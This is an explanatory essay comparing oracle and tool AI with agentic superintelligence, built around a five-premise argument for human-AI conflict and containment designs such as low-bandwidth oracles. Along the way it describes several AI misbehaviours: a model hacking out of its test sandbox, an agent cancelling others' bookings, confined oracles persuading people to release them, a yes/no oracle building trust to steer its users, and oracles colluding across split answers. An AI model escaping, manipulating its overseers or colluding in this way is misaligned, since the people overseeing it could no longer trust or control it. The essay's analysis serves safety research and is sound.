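# Whether AI systems that only answer questions pose the same conflict risks as agentic superintelligence

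## Answering, acting and the case for conflict

An oracle AI is a highly capable AI system that affects the world only by answering questions. Philosophers and AI safety researchers have debated for well over a decade whether such a system would be safer than an agentic superintelligence, which is far more capable than people in nearly every field and pursues goals by acting in the world without needing approval for each step. The fear is that an agentic superintelligence's goals might be incompatible with human interests, and that it might then act to get its way. An oracle seems unlikely to do this because it does nothing until somebody types a question, so people who propose building oracles hope to get answers from a highly capable system without coming into conflict with it.

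Weaker versions of both kinds of system are already in use. Raghavan and Schneier (2026), in *AIs as Modern Genies*, describe how AI went within a few years from playing chess to answering questions in dialogue, and then to using real accounts and credentials to browse the web, send email, deploy code and move money. An AI at the middle stage can be called an "answering system", meaning any AI whose only outputs are answers to people's questions, however capable it is and however it works inside. How much removing the ability to act reduces the danger depends on which assumptions the argument for conflict requires.

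### Oracles, tools, genies, sovereigns and agents

The usual definition of an oracle comes from *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012), a journal article on how one might control such a system. It defines an oracle as an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". A pocket calculator is a simple example, superhuman at arithmetic but limited to a small display. The definition restricts what the system does but not how it works inside, and two oracles could give the same answers for years even if only one of them had goals. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) allows for both kinds, as Katja Grace explains in *Superintelligence 15*, a chapter summary for an online reading group: an oracle might have no goals at all, or it might be a rational agent that can act only through its answers.

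Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom worry that a superintelligent system would have great power to steer the future according to its goals, and that those goals may be flawed. Solving this problem in general has proved harder than researchers expected. Limiting the system to answering questions reduces its power but does not eliminate it. They conclude that such a system, called an oracle, might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

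*Tool AI* is a term from Holden Karnofsky, who in 2012 criticised AI safety researchers for neglecting it. He meant software that works out options and shows them to a person to use or discard, but does not carry them out. His example, which Grace's *Superintelligence 16* reproduces at length, is Google Maps. It scores the possible routes and shows the best one, and the driver takes it or changes the settings. A tool in this sense has no motivation, whereas an oracle may have plenty.

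A *genie* carries out a high-level command and then waits for another. An industrial robot is an ordinary example. A more troubling one, from Raghavan and Schneier, is an AI agent that got its user into a full gym class by figuring out how to cancel other people's reservations. A *sovereign* acts on its own to pursue aims that may be long-term, as an automated trading system does on a small scale. The term also covers less powerful systems than it suggests. Grace notes that an AI with an ordinary office job would count as a sovereign, as would an artificial human.

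Bostrom thinks the line between genies and sovereigns is fine, and that oracles, genies and sovereigns could each more or less emulate the others. An oracle, for example, can write the blueprint for what a genie would have built. The labels therefore describe different approaches to keeping control, not different levels of ability. Bostrom still regards a genie as more dangerous than an oracle, because anyone who wanted to confine a genie tightly would do better to deny it access to the world and ask it for blueprints. He also warns that the overall ordering by safety is less obvious than it looks, partly because any machine that obeys one person makes everybody else depend on that person.

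*Agent* is a broader term for a system that selects actions because of the outcomes it expects them to have. A chess computer that plays its own moves is an agent within the game, since it would choose a different move if it expected the first to lose. Genies and sovereigns are agents, an oracle may be one, and a tool is by definition not an agent.

This definition is harder to apply than it looks. According to *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), every system with outputs can be described as pursuing a goal, even a rock with the "goal" of rolling downhill, so calling something an agent always requires a further principle about which goals are meaningful. One popular principle, which goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is to ask whether the description helps explain what the system does. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) instead uses a causal definition, centred on the ability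 to generate actions toward an objective, and observes that AI researchers set much looser conditions for agency than researchers who study human behaviour do. The causal definition is the useful one for the question of conflict because it excludes things like the rock, which rolls regardless of what lies at the bottom of the hill and can't plan around attempts to stop it.

### Five premises

The argument that an agentic superintelligence would come into conflict with people has many versions. Most of them need something like the following:

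1. The system has goals about the world.
2. Those goals differ from what people want.
3. Pursuing them leads the system to seek instrumental goals, things that help with almost any other goal, such as resources or staying switched on. It therefore competes with people for resources and resists correction.
4. It has the ability to prevail, and the affordances. (An affordance is a means of affecting the world that somebody has given the system, such as a text channel, a web browser or a bank account.)
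5. No bargain between the system and people holds.

Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, offers two reasons in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* to expect AI systems to have goals. The leading companies say they want highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, and such systems need goals. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) has also already produced game-playing programs that chain single moves into complex plans. These reasons are decent for the long-term planning agents Goldstein says he is writing about, but neither has much bearing on a product whose maker only wants good answers.

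The argument for a mismatch of goals does not assume malice. Developers cannot write a goal directly into a modern AI system, so the system acquires one indirectly during training. According to Goldstein, the reward may fail to capture what the designers meant, or a goal that matched their intentions in training may no longer match them in a new setting. A modest difference in goals is enough for the argument if the next premise establishes that such differences lead to rivalry.

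That next premise comes mostly from Stephen Omohundro. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that even a chess-playing robot would be dangerous unless its makers designed it very carefully. Its goal is to play good chess, and it can't play if somebody turns it off, so it has a reason to prevent that even though its designers never mentioned survival. It also has a reason to protect its goal from modification, since a robot rebuilt to care about something else would play less chess. A later essay on Omohundro's site, *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), extends the example to economics: more computing power would allow deeper analysis, money would buy chess books and tutors, and copies of the robot in several places would make the loss of any one less serious. The same reasoning applies to goals other than chess, and Bostrom (2014) made the general claim central to his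 book. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) says his nine-year-old nephew follows the argument easily, and complains that very smart people still dispute it.

*The Fantasies Around Basic AI Drives* (2018), a post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research project at Utrecht University, raises the fair objection that an algorithm's goal has no meaning outside the search space its designers defined for it. A chess program searches over chess moves, and "stop the technician" is not a chess move, so extra computing power will never lead the program to consider it.

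This is correct about actual chess programs, and it is a good reason not to picture a desktop chess engine plotting against its owner. Omohundro's robot, however, is a planner whose options include events in the room. The dispute is therefore about how much of the world a system's options cover. An AI agent with internet access has options that cover much of it. Raghavan and Schneier report that in July 2026 OpenAI set an unreleased model a hacking test inside an isolated environment, and that the model hacked its way onto the open internet and into another company. The model went outside the search space its developers had set while working on a narrow task. This is evidence about a system with tools and a task to complete, but it shows little about a system that can only write a reply. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about off-switches and money, but that does not mean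 it ranks its options by their effect on either.

The instrumental argument is also stronger when the goal is more open-ended. An entry on the forum LessWrong describes a genie as a system for limited tasks, which it can complete with a bounded amount of effort and resources. Such a task gives a system less reason to gather resources than a goal it could always advance a little further with another dollar or processor. Answering one question sounds more like a bounded task than being as accurate as possible for ever.

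The fourth premise combines ability and affordances because neither is enough alone. Goldstein estimates that even systems of roughly human-level power could carry out cyberattacks, chemical and biological attacks or drone attacks. But they would need some channel for doing so.

### Why a bargain might fail

People often leave out the last premise, but the argument is incomplete without it. Rivals with opposed interests usually do not fight, because fighting destroys part of what they are fighting over. Goldstein uses James Fearon's bargaining model of war, a standard tool in political science, to ask whether this reason for peace would hold between people and AI systems.

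Two parties, A and B, dispute a pot of resources worth 1. If they go to war, A wins with probability *p*, and the winner takes the pot minus a fraction *d* that the war destroys. A therefore expects *p*(1 − *d*) from fighting, and B expects (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). These amounts add up to 1 − *d*, which is less than the whole pot, so some division always gives both sides more than war would. Suppose the chances are even and war destroys a fifth of the pot. Each side then expects 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 from fighting, and any deal that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 leaves both better off. In general, A's share has to lie between *p*(1 − *d*) and 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). The width of this range is *d*, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal. The paper gives the upper limit as (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), but that is the least B would accept, not the most A could get.

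War happens in this model when bargaining fails, and Goldstein thinks the usual causes of failure are especially likely here. One is an *information failure*, in which the parties disagree about who would win. Suppose the AI side puts its own chance at 80%, people think the odds are even, and fighting would destroy a fifth of the pot. The AI side then expects to get 0.64 of the pot from war, and people expect 0.4. These shares add up to more than 1, so no division can satisfy both. More generally, if war destroys a share *d* of the pot, no deal can satisfy both sides when the AI side's estimate of its chance of winning exceeds people's estimate of that chance by more than *d*/(1 − *d*), which is 25 percentage points in this case. The less war destroys, the smaller the disagreement needed to rule out a deal.

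Disagreements of that size are easy to imagine. Tests of AI capability measure the share of questions a system gets right, and nobody knows how to convert that into a probability of winning a war. There are no earlier wars of this kind to learn from. Developers have little insight into how a trained network will pursue its goals, and both sides have an incentive to bluff. Officials who regard AI systems as permanently docile may put their own chance of victory at 1 and never think of making an offer.

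Bargaining can also fail because of a *commitment problem*, in which both sides prefer some deal to war but neither can trust the other to keep it. The version that matters most for AI is a shift in power. In a made-up example, people would win a war with probability 0.6 this year but only 0.2 from next year on. War destroys a fifth of the pot as before, the dispute recurs for ten years, and whoever wins a war keeps what is left for all ten. Fighting now is worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 = 4.8 to the human side. Under a peace deal, the most people could get is the entire pot this year and then 0.36 a year, since the stronger AI side will later accept no less than 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 a year. That comes to 1 + 9 × 0.36 = 4.24. Even the most generous peace is worth less to people than an immediate war, although both sides agree on every number, because the AI side cannot make a binding promise about what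 it will demand once it is stronger.

Goldstein expects such shifts because AI capabilities grow with data and computing power, sometimes in sudden jumps, and because AI systems increasingly help to improve AI systems. He also links bargaining to instrumental goals. An agreement that lets people keep an off-switch affects who holds power, so it changes the odds on which every later agreement depends. So does an agreement on whether an AI system may improve itself. A system of the kind Omohundro describes would most want to settle these two issues in its own favour, and they are unusually hard to compromise on.

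Another commitment problem is that the two sides may be unable to make credible promises to limit a war once it has started. In Goldstein's example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if both wage total war, while a side that holds back alone gets nothing. Human enemies sometimes limit their wars by using focal points, which are stopping places that both sides recognise without discussion, such as a coastline or the rule against using nuclear weapons. AI systems may have no cities or civilians that an enemy could spare in return for similar restraint.

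This analysis applies less well to superintelligence. Goldstein restricts his model to AI systems of roughly human-level power because a vastly stronger party has little to bargain about, which he compares to people stepping on anthills. In the formula, if A wins with probability 0.99 and war destroys only 2% of the pot, A will accept nothing below 0.97. A bargain is still possible, but it gives people at most 3%. Against an agentic superintelligence, the last premise therefore holds because the stronger side has no need to concede anything, rather than because of mistrust. Information failures and power shifts matter most before AI becomes that powerful, while the outcome is still in doubt.

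### What "passive" means

None of the five premises mentions activity as such, and calling a system "passive" does not by itself refute any of them. The word covers several properties that people usually think of together.

LawZero, a nonprofit that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio launched in 2025, works on AI systems that are safe by design. Its non-technical overview, *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, proposes a predictor without goals. The overview divides agency into three parts, each a matter of degree. *Affordances* are the actions open to a system. A scale can only display weights, a chess robot can move pieces, and a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. *Goal-directedness* is the capacity to prefer some outcomes to others, all else being equal. *Intelligence* covers learning, memory and reasoning. The plan is to keep the intelligence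 and reduce the other two.

An example from Fornasiere and colleagues shows how little a system needs to count as goal-directed. A classifier, a program that sorts cases into classes, is trained with the ordinary log-likelihood score, which rewards it for having assigned a high probability to whatever turned out to be true. When the evidence is evenly balanced, its best report is 50%, and they call this classifier free of goals. If the scoring counts one class double, the best report for that class on the same evidence becomes two thirds, and they say that the classifier has a preference. This preference is minimal, since it involves no plan and switching the classifier off would not frustrate it. But the output now favors one class for a reason other than the evidence, and somebody had to choose which class to favor.

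LawZero's researchers make the safety claim more strongly in some papers than in others. *The Scientist AI* claims that removing any one of the three parts substantially reduces the risk. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier paper by Bengio and colleagues, makes the stronger claim that a system needs all three to be dangerous in the relevant way. This is easy to accept for a system with no affordances, which cannot affect anything, but every useful answering system has some affordances because somebody reads what it writes.

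For testing the argument for conflict, a finer division than affordances and goals is more useful. An answering system may have any of these five properties:

| Property | Premise it would block |
|---|---|
| It outputs only text | That it has the affordances to prevail |
| It speaks only when asked | That it competes for resources and resists correction, so far as this takes steps nobody requested |
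| It keeps no memory between questions | The same premise, so far as competing and resisting take plans longer than one answer |
| It has no preference about outcomes | That it has goals about the world, and with it everything built on those goals |
| Its training never took account of what its answers brought about | None directly; it removes one way in which the system could have acquired goals |

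The entries in the right-hand column differ considerably in strength. Restricting a system to text does not reduce its ability, and the restriction works only to the extent that the people and programs receiving the text don't act on it.

A commenter in the discussion of *Superintelligence 16* treats speaking only when asked as the mark of a tool, something that "always waits, that defaults to doing nothing". Another participant doubts that this makes much difference once someone presses the start button. A system that waits cannot choose when to speak, and people can leave it alone. But waiting is only a small restriction if the system receives questions around the clock, and it does not limit what the answers contain.

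Memory is the trickiest of the five. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that goal-directedness requires a persistent state, because a system pursuing a goal must keep track of what the goal is. A system that forgets every conversation could still meet this requirement through its parameters, the numbers that training fixed and that every answer draws on. If training left a preference in them, it would affect every conversation, and copies of the system would lean the same way without remembering what the others did. Forgetting does rule out plans that depend on details from earlier conversations, such as what a particular user believed, unless the system can leave itself notes somewhere. But it also makes agreements harder for the system to keep, which supports the pessimists about bargaining.

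Having no preference about outcomes is the property that would most reduce the risk of conflict, since a system that favours no outcome has nothing to compete for or bargain over. It is also the hardest property to check, because no one can see it from outside. A maker can far more easily verify that a system has no internet connection or that it deletes its records. LawZero uses the term "implicit agency" for goal-seeking that no one asked for and that may not be visible in a system's answers.

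In practice, a system can have some of these properties without the others. For example, a chat assistant might have no internet access and a developer who deletes every conversation when it ends and, once a month, adjusts the model towards the kinds of answer that users rated highly. Most people would call this assistant passive. It certainly has three of the five properties, since it outputs only text, speaks only when asked and remembers nobody. It lacks a fourth, because its training depends on how its answers affected the people who read them. It may or may not have the most important property, not being goal-directed, because Fornasiere and colleagues list reinforcement learning from human feedback among the things that can easily make a language model goal-directed.

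The opposite case is Grace's thought experiment of an "autonomous tool", a program that continually reads scientific papers and writes accurate, engaging science books unprompted, without trying to bring about any particular outcome. It may well keep extensive records of what it has read. It seems busier than the chat assistant, but the argument for conflict applies less to it because the first premise fails.

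This is also why two defenders of answering systems can reach the same conclusion by almost entirely different reasoning. Karnofsky considers his tool safe because it has no goals. One commenter on *Superintelligence 16*, who also favours oracles, assumes that an oracle has goals but considers it safe because its constraints leave it too weak to do harm. Evidence that a system has acquired goals would defeat Karnofsky's argument but not the commenter's, while evidence that text alone can do great damage would mainly weaken the commenter's.

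Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on AI risk, denied that a system could have no preferences. In a passage quoted in *Superintelligence 15*, he argues that a system needs goals even to decide how to think. It has to plan how to acquire knowledge, pick the right answer from a vast number of possible ones and improve its own code, and none of that happens by accident. He suggests that people overlook this because telling someone the time does not feel like pursuing a goal, although it draws on a lifetime of purposeful activity. *Oracle AI*, a reference entry on the Alignment Forum, argues more briefly that very few of the things a system might believe are correct, so whatever picks out the correct ones is an optimisation process with correct beliefs as its goal.

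Even if one grants that, the first premise requires goals about the world, and a goal of having correct beliefs need not be one. Grace illustrates the difference with an imagined machine that describes the main consequences of whatever its user is planning. It picks an improbably apt output from a huge space, as Yudkowsky says it must, but it picks the output for its accuracy, not for the effect it will have. Yudkowsky's argument is strongest for an oracle that directs its own learning, deciding what to investigate and rewriting its own code, because such a system is already acting before anyone asks it a question. The argument is weaker for a model whose developers chose the data, ran the training and then stopped.

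## How answers affect the world through the people who read them

Answers can lead to harm through the people who read them in two ways, which call for different defences. A reader who already wants to hurt others may use a correct answer to do so. Or an answer may change what the reader believes or wants, possibly in a direction that suits the system, and the reader may then act on it.

### Harm from correct answers

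A person can use an answering system to cause harm even if the system is indifferent to everything that happens after it replies, just as a poisoner can learn from a chemistry textbook. Such misuse requires none of the five premises in the argument for conflict, because the hostile goal belongs to the user, and making the system more passive does not remove that goal. The conflict is between people, with the AI only as a source of information.

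An AI agent could carry out the parts of a harmful plan that need only a computer, but someone using a system that only answers questions has to do every step themselves. How much safer this makes the system depends on how hard it is to turn good answers into successful action. Researchers have studied this closely in biology, where the worry is that a chatbot could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus.

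Language models appear to give people a lot of help on written tests. According to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI capabilities, OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on eight sets of computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity. The models often did better on their own, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give. The Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that leading experts averaged 22% on one virology test, novices with language models 28%, and the latest models alone between 55% and 61%.

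Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether help from language models carries over to a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance in four-hour sessions on tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many participants completed the core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles.

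Four of the 77 people with language models completed it (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%), so the models gave no visible advantage on the main measure. The more detailed results tended to favor the language-model group. About 69% of that group succeeded at growing cells, against 55% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The language-model group also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that language models multiply success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

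With only nine finishers, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Its designers had planned for completion rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rate they saw, a trial of this size had roughly a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success. Other features of the trial could have made it overstate or understate the risk. Hong and colleagues supplied a fully equipped laboratory and switched off the safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, and a real attacker would have neither advantage. But the participants had only four hours of training in using language models, and the models dated from mid-2025.

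The novices may have failed because they lacked *tacit knowledge*, the practical skill that people pick up at the bench and can't get from text. If so, better answers would not help much, and an answering system would stay fairly safe in this field. But Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told the Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

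A newer analysis by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, supports Torres. They went back to the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for the DNA task. In the language-model group, 60 people requested materials, and the original count had 56 of them requesting the right ones. Many, however, had asked for several pieces of DNA, of which only some were right. The notebooks show that 27 people used a wrong combination in their last attempt and another four used a wrong method. That leaves 29 who could have succeeded, and 12 did. The success rate at the hands-on stage was therefore up to 41%, not the 21% that the original count suggests.

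Rodriguez and colleagues add that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. This makes the trial less reassuring, since an oracle is by assumption usually right. But it doesn't show that 2026 models would produce a large effect. The people who chose the wrong DNA might have failed in the lab anyway, and finding out would take another trial.

Other biosecurity researchers doubt that inexperience was ever much of a barrier. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. Some potential attackers also have scientific training. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases in which scientists used Anthropic's chatbot for research that could have supported biological weapons. Anthropic, an AI company, blocked the chats and disclosed the cases in September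 2026. A trained scientist can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question, so a trial on beginners is weak evidence about that risk.

Even a large effect on novices would not increase the risk of an outbreak by the same proportion. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a future repeat of the trial in which language models multiplied novices' success by five, and they associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. That is still a large increase in risk from a system that only answers questions.

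### The power an oracle gives its owner

Governments and companies could misuse an oracle, as could lone novices. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom argued in 2012 that the first group to own a superhuman oracle would gain great power, so competing groups would have reason to cut corners to be first. The oracle would not have to act itself, because a government that asks how to break a rival's codes, or a fund that asks what prices will do next month, already employs people who can act on the answers. The obstacles that held back the novices in Boston hardly apply to an owner with laboratories and expert staff.

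A made-up example shows why such a group might skimp on safety. Suppose it is racing one rival and could spend an extra year on precautions. The extra year would cut its chance of a disastrous accident from 10% to 1%, but also its chance of finishing first from 80% to 50%. If the group only wants to finish first without an accident, its chance of success is 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% without the extra year and 0.5 × 0.99 = 49.5% with it, so it skips the precautions. This calculation leaves out the harm an accident would do to everyone else.

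Developers racing to build an oracle could cut corners by loosening the restrictions that make it an oracle. Limits on the length of answers and time spent checking them make the system less valuable to its owner, and connecting it to tools makes it more valuable. The same race would take place over an agentic superintelligence, but a ruler or company that feared losing control of an agent might want an obedient oracle more, because it seems to offer the same power without goals of its own that could conflict with theirs.

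### Answers that change the reader's mind

An answer can also influence a reader who had no harmful plan. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared how well current AI systems and skilled humans persuade people through text. They ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with a human or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told the participants whether their partner was a human or an AI. To separate persuasion from the effect of chatting itself, Hackenburg and colleagues compared the ratings with those of people who had talked to an AI about a neutral subject.

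Most groups of human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000, and the debaters among them had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary crowd workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
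| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About three hours of live practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | Chose the issues and researched them for about eight hours | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | Eight more hours with the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, competed with professional fundraisers to persuade participants to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for the fundraisers.

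The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took a minute and a half. Across the different groups of persuaders, the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation predicted the size of the shift very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of false claims had almost no relation to whether participants felt their partner had made things up. This weakens the case for relying on readers to act as a filter on an answering system.

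Most of the shift had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, between five and ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to a level indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared. A single chat evidently has little lasting effect, although the experiments leave open what daily conversations with the same system would do. Fading also offers little protection when readers act at once, as the donors did, and an oracle trying to gain more access would need its supervisor to agree only once.

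These experiments are evidence of ability but not of motive, because Hackenburg and colleagues instructed every model to persuade and gave it a strategy that had worked in earlier research. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) mentions informal role-plays in which one person plays a confined oracle and tries to talk another into releasing it. The oracle players succeeded surprisingly often, but they too were trying to persuade because the game required it. To find evidence of motive, researchers would need to ask a system neutral questions and check whether its answers push readers towards something the system would gain from.

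Answers that push readers in some direction would not show that the system has goals either. A system may flatter its readers because training rewarded it for their approval, or sway them because it writes long replies full of claims. The company that runs it may also have chosen the direction. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that suppliers could tilt public debates by deciding which positions their models will argue for, which is a present-day version of the power an oracle's owner would have. The experiments therefore strengthen the fourth premise of the argument about conflict, on ability and affordances, by showing that a text channel is a more powerful means of influence than it looks, but they do not support the first premise, that the system has goals about the world.

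### Narrowing the channel

One way to limit an AI's influence through text is to let it write less. Hackenburg and colleagues tested a mild version of this by making the AI write replies of about 55 words and wait about 92 seconds before each one. Its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, which still left it about as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world.

Much tighter limits are possible, and they can be measured in *bits*. A yes/no answer carries one bit, because the system chooses between two possibilities. Each further answer doubles the number of sequences it can produce, so twenty answers allow 2²⁰, or about a million. An answer chosen from a list of eight approved ones carries three bits, since 2³ = 8. By comparison, if a writer could use only a thousand different words, each word would carry about ten bits and a 294-word reply nearly 3,000. Most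 of those word combinations are nonsense, but far too many make sense for anyone to inspect them all in advance.

Armstrong and O'Rourke propose a *low-bandwidth oracle*. Their deliberately pessimistic model treats the oracle as an agent that wants to escape. At least one possible output would eventually lead people to release it, which would bring it the highest possible reward. An intelligent oracle that could choose any output would pick that one, so the designers restrict it to a list of answers that contains no such output. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, the reward depends only on answers that nobody reads.

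The list can be very useful for questions that suit it. In one example, the list contains companies, and the oracle has to name the one whose shares will do best over the next week. Its reward is (*n* − *r*)/(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of companies and *r* is the actual rank of its choice. With eight companies, naming the best earns 1, the third best 5/7 and the worst 0. For questions without a clear right answer, such as which research project to fund, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding both the oracle's choice and one picked at random, and rewarding the oracle for how much better its choice does.

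The design depends on several conditions besides the list. The reward has to be *episodic*, so that the oracle maximizes only the reward for its next answer. Otherwise it might give a series of answers that are individually harmless but dangerous together. Announcing an answer also should not change which answer is best. Questions about share prices can fail this condition if investors rush to buy whatever the oracle names.

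Using several oracles brings back the problem of combined messages. Suppose the designers trust any message of up to five bits, which allows 32 answers, but have a question with 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and a second oracle for the rest, since 32 × 32 = 1,024. If nobody can check the first half before the second arrives, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message, and both gain when people read the whole message and release the oracles. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose breaking the question into parts whose answers people can verify and reward one at a time.

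To decide how long an answer can safely be, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and permitting only shorter ones. But the danger of a message depends on what its readers are already set up to do with it. Answering "yes" to a question about tomorrow's weather is harmless, while the same answer to "Should we run the program you wrote last year?" could lead people to run thousands of lines of code that nobody understands. People therefore have to limit both the length of the system's answers and what they have prepared to do in response.

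### Whether a yes/no oracle could steer its users

According to one argument from an online forum, a superintelligent oracle would be unsafe even if it could answer only yes or no. In the imagined scenario, the oracle answers correctly for long enough to earn people's trust. Meanwhile, it works out a procedure that would achieve its goal if people carried it out. Any procedure can be written as a string of ones and zeros, so the oracle can encode this one in its yes/no answers. Its trusting users then carry out the procedure without realizing what the result will be.

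This argument assumes that the oracle cares about some result in the world, that the result depends on what people do, and that the oracle values it enough to use many answers to build trust first. An oracle with a truly episodic reward has no reason to build trust that only helps later, and one with no preference about outcomes has no reason to influence them. The argument therefore shows at most how a conflict might proceed if the oracle already cared about some result in the world. It cannot show that a yes/no oracle would come into conflict with people.

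Even then, the fact that answers can spell out any string is weak evidence that people will carry it out, because the users choose the questions. An oracle can't dictate a program to people who are asking about crop yields. They would have to ask for the program's first bit, then the second, and so on. A malicious user might do that. A one-kilobyte program has 8,192 bits, so at one question a minute, eight hours a day, it would take about 17 days. This is misuse again, and it shows that limiting each answer achieves little without also limiting the number of questions.

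Limited steering is more plausible. Suppose a government asks an oracle whether each of twenty proposed projects will succeed, and funds those that get a yes. The answers select one of about a million possible funding plans, and an oracle with a hidden goal could prefer some of these plans to others. If officials can independently check fifteen of the answers, and would shut the system down if they caught it lying, the oracle can safely lie only in the other five. That leaves it 32 plans to choose from, all made up of projects the officials had already proposed. Fixing the questions in advance would limit the oracle further, because it could not use one answer to influence what people ask next.

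Such an oracle could still do harm if one of the twenty projects were disastrous and nobody could check it, but the oracle could not introduce a disastrous project of its own. People lose that protection when they ask for a design instead of a choice among projects. A ten-page design has about 5,000 words, or some 50,000 bits at ten bits a word, which is ten thousand times the limit in Armstrong and O'Rourke's example.

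## When the answer is a plan

A plan is usually more useful than a yes or no, because people often don't know what their options are. Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought a highly capable system could safely find the options if people still made the decision. He argued for tool AI in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a research organisation Yudkowsky had co-founded. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the argument in full.

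### Karnofsky's case for tools

Karnofsky compares two programs, an agent and a tool. Both use a fixed body of data to work out which action would most increase some quantity. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool describes it, along with its likely effects and the other actions that scored well. Google Maps works like the tool. Watson, the IBM program that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could work either way. On the show it chose and gave its own answers, but it could instead just list its best candidate answers with their scores.

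The tool version has no instruction to increase the quantity in the real world. It calculates which action would do so and prints the result, so Karnofsky considers it a category error to say that the program wants anything. The program may misinterpret a question and rank a bad option first, but it gains nothing if the user accepts that option, so there is no reason to expect it to present the option deceptively.

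Karnofsky had already sketched such a program in an exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. The sketch that Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) discuss is pseudocode, an outline of a program that no computer could run as it stands. It works as follows:

1. `construct_utility_function` turns the user's request into a rule for scoring outcomes. Karnofsky thinks a human-level understanding of what the user wants would be enough for this.
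2. A `foreach` loop goes through all the possible actions, which are a fixed list.
3. `prediction_function` forecasts the outcome of each action from a fixed set of data, too large for any person to process.
4. The scoring rule gives each forecast a number.
5. If the number is the highest so far, the program stores that action as the leader.
6. `report` shows the user the leading action once the loop has finished. It breaks the action into parts and displays forecasts for different times and assumptions.

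Suppose a town asks for the cheapest way to halve its road deaths. The loop compares options such as speed limits, roundabouts and speed cameras, and the report recommends twelve roundabouts, with a forecast of costs and deaths for each year. The program contains no code to carry out this plan. The council can ask what would happen if it built only six roundabouts.

Karnofsky thought that only `prediction_function` needed abilities beyond those of existing people and computers, and Tallinn said it was also the function that worried him. Tallinn suspected that the program was either a narrow AI, safe only because it was bad at something important such as predicting people, or actually a full oracle. He also asked what would stop an oracle from doing damage while it worked on a very hard question. An early version of this worry was that it might turn the whole planet into computing hardware.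 Karnofsky replied that the program would use the data and hardware it already had. If more data would help, it could report that, and people could decide whether to collect it.

### What the outline leaves open

Yudkowsky replied in 2012 that the tool sounds safe largely because Karnofsky describes it in English. Somebody would have to turn "just make suggestions" into mathematics, and Yudkowsky expected this to go wrong in ways that are hard to see in the English description.

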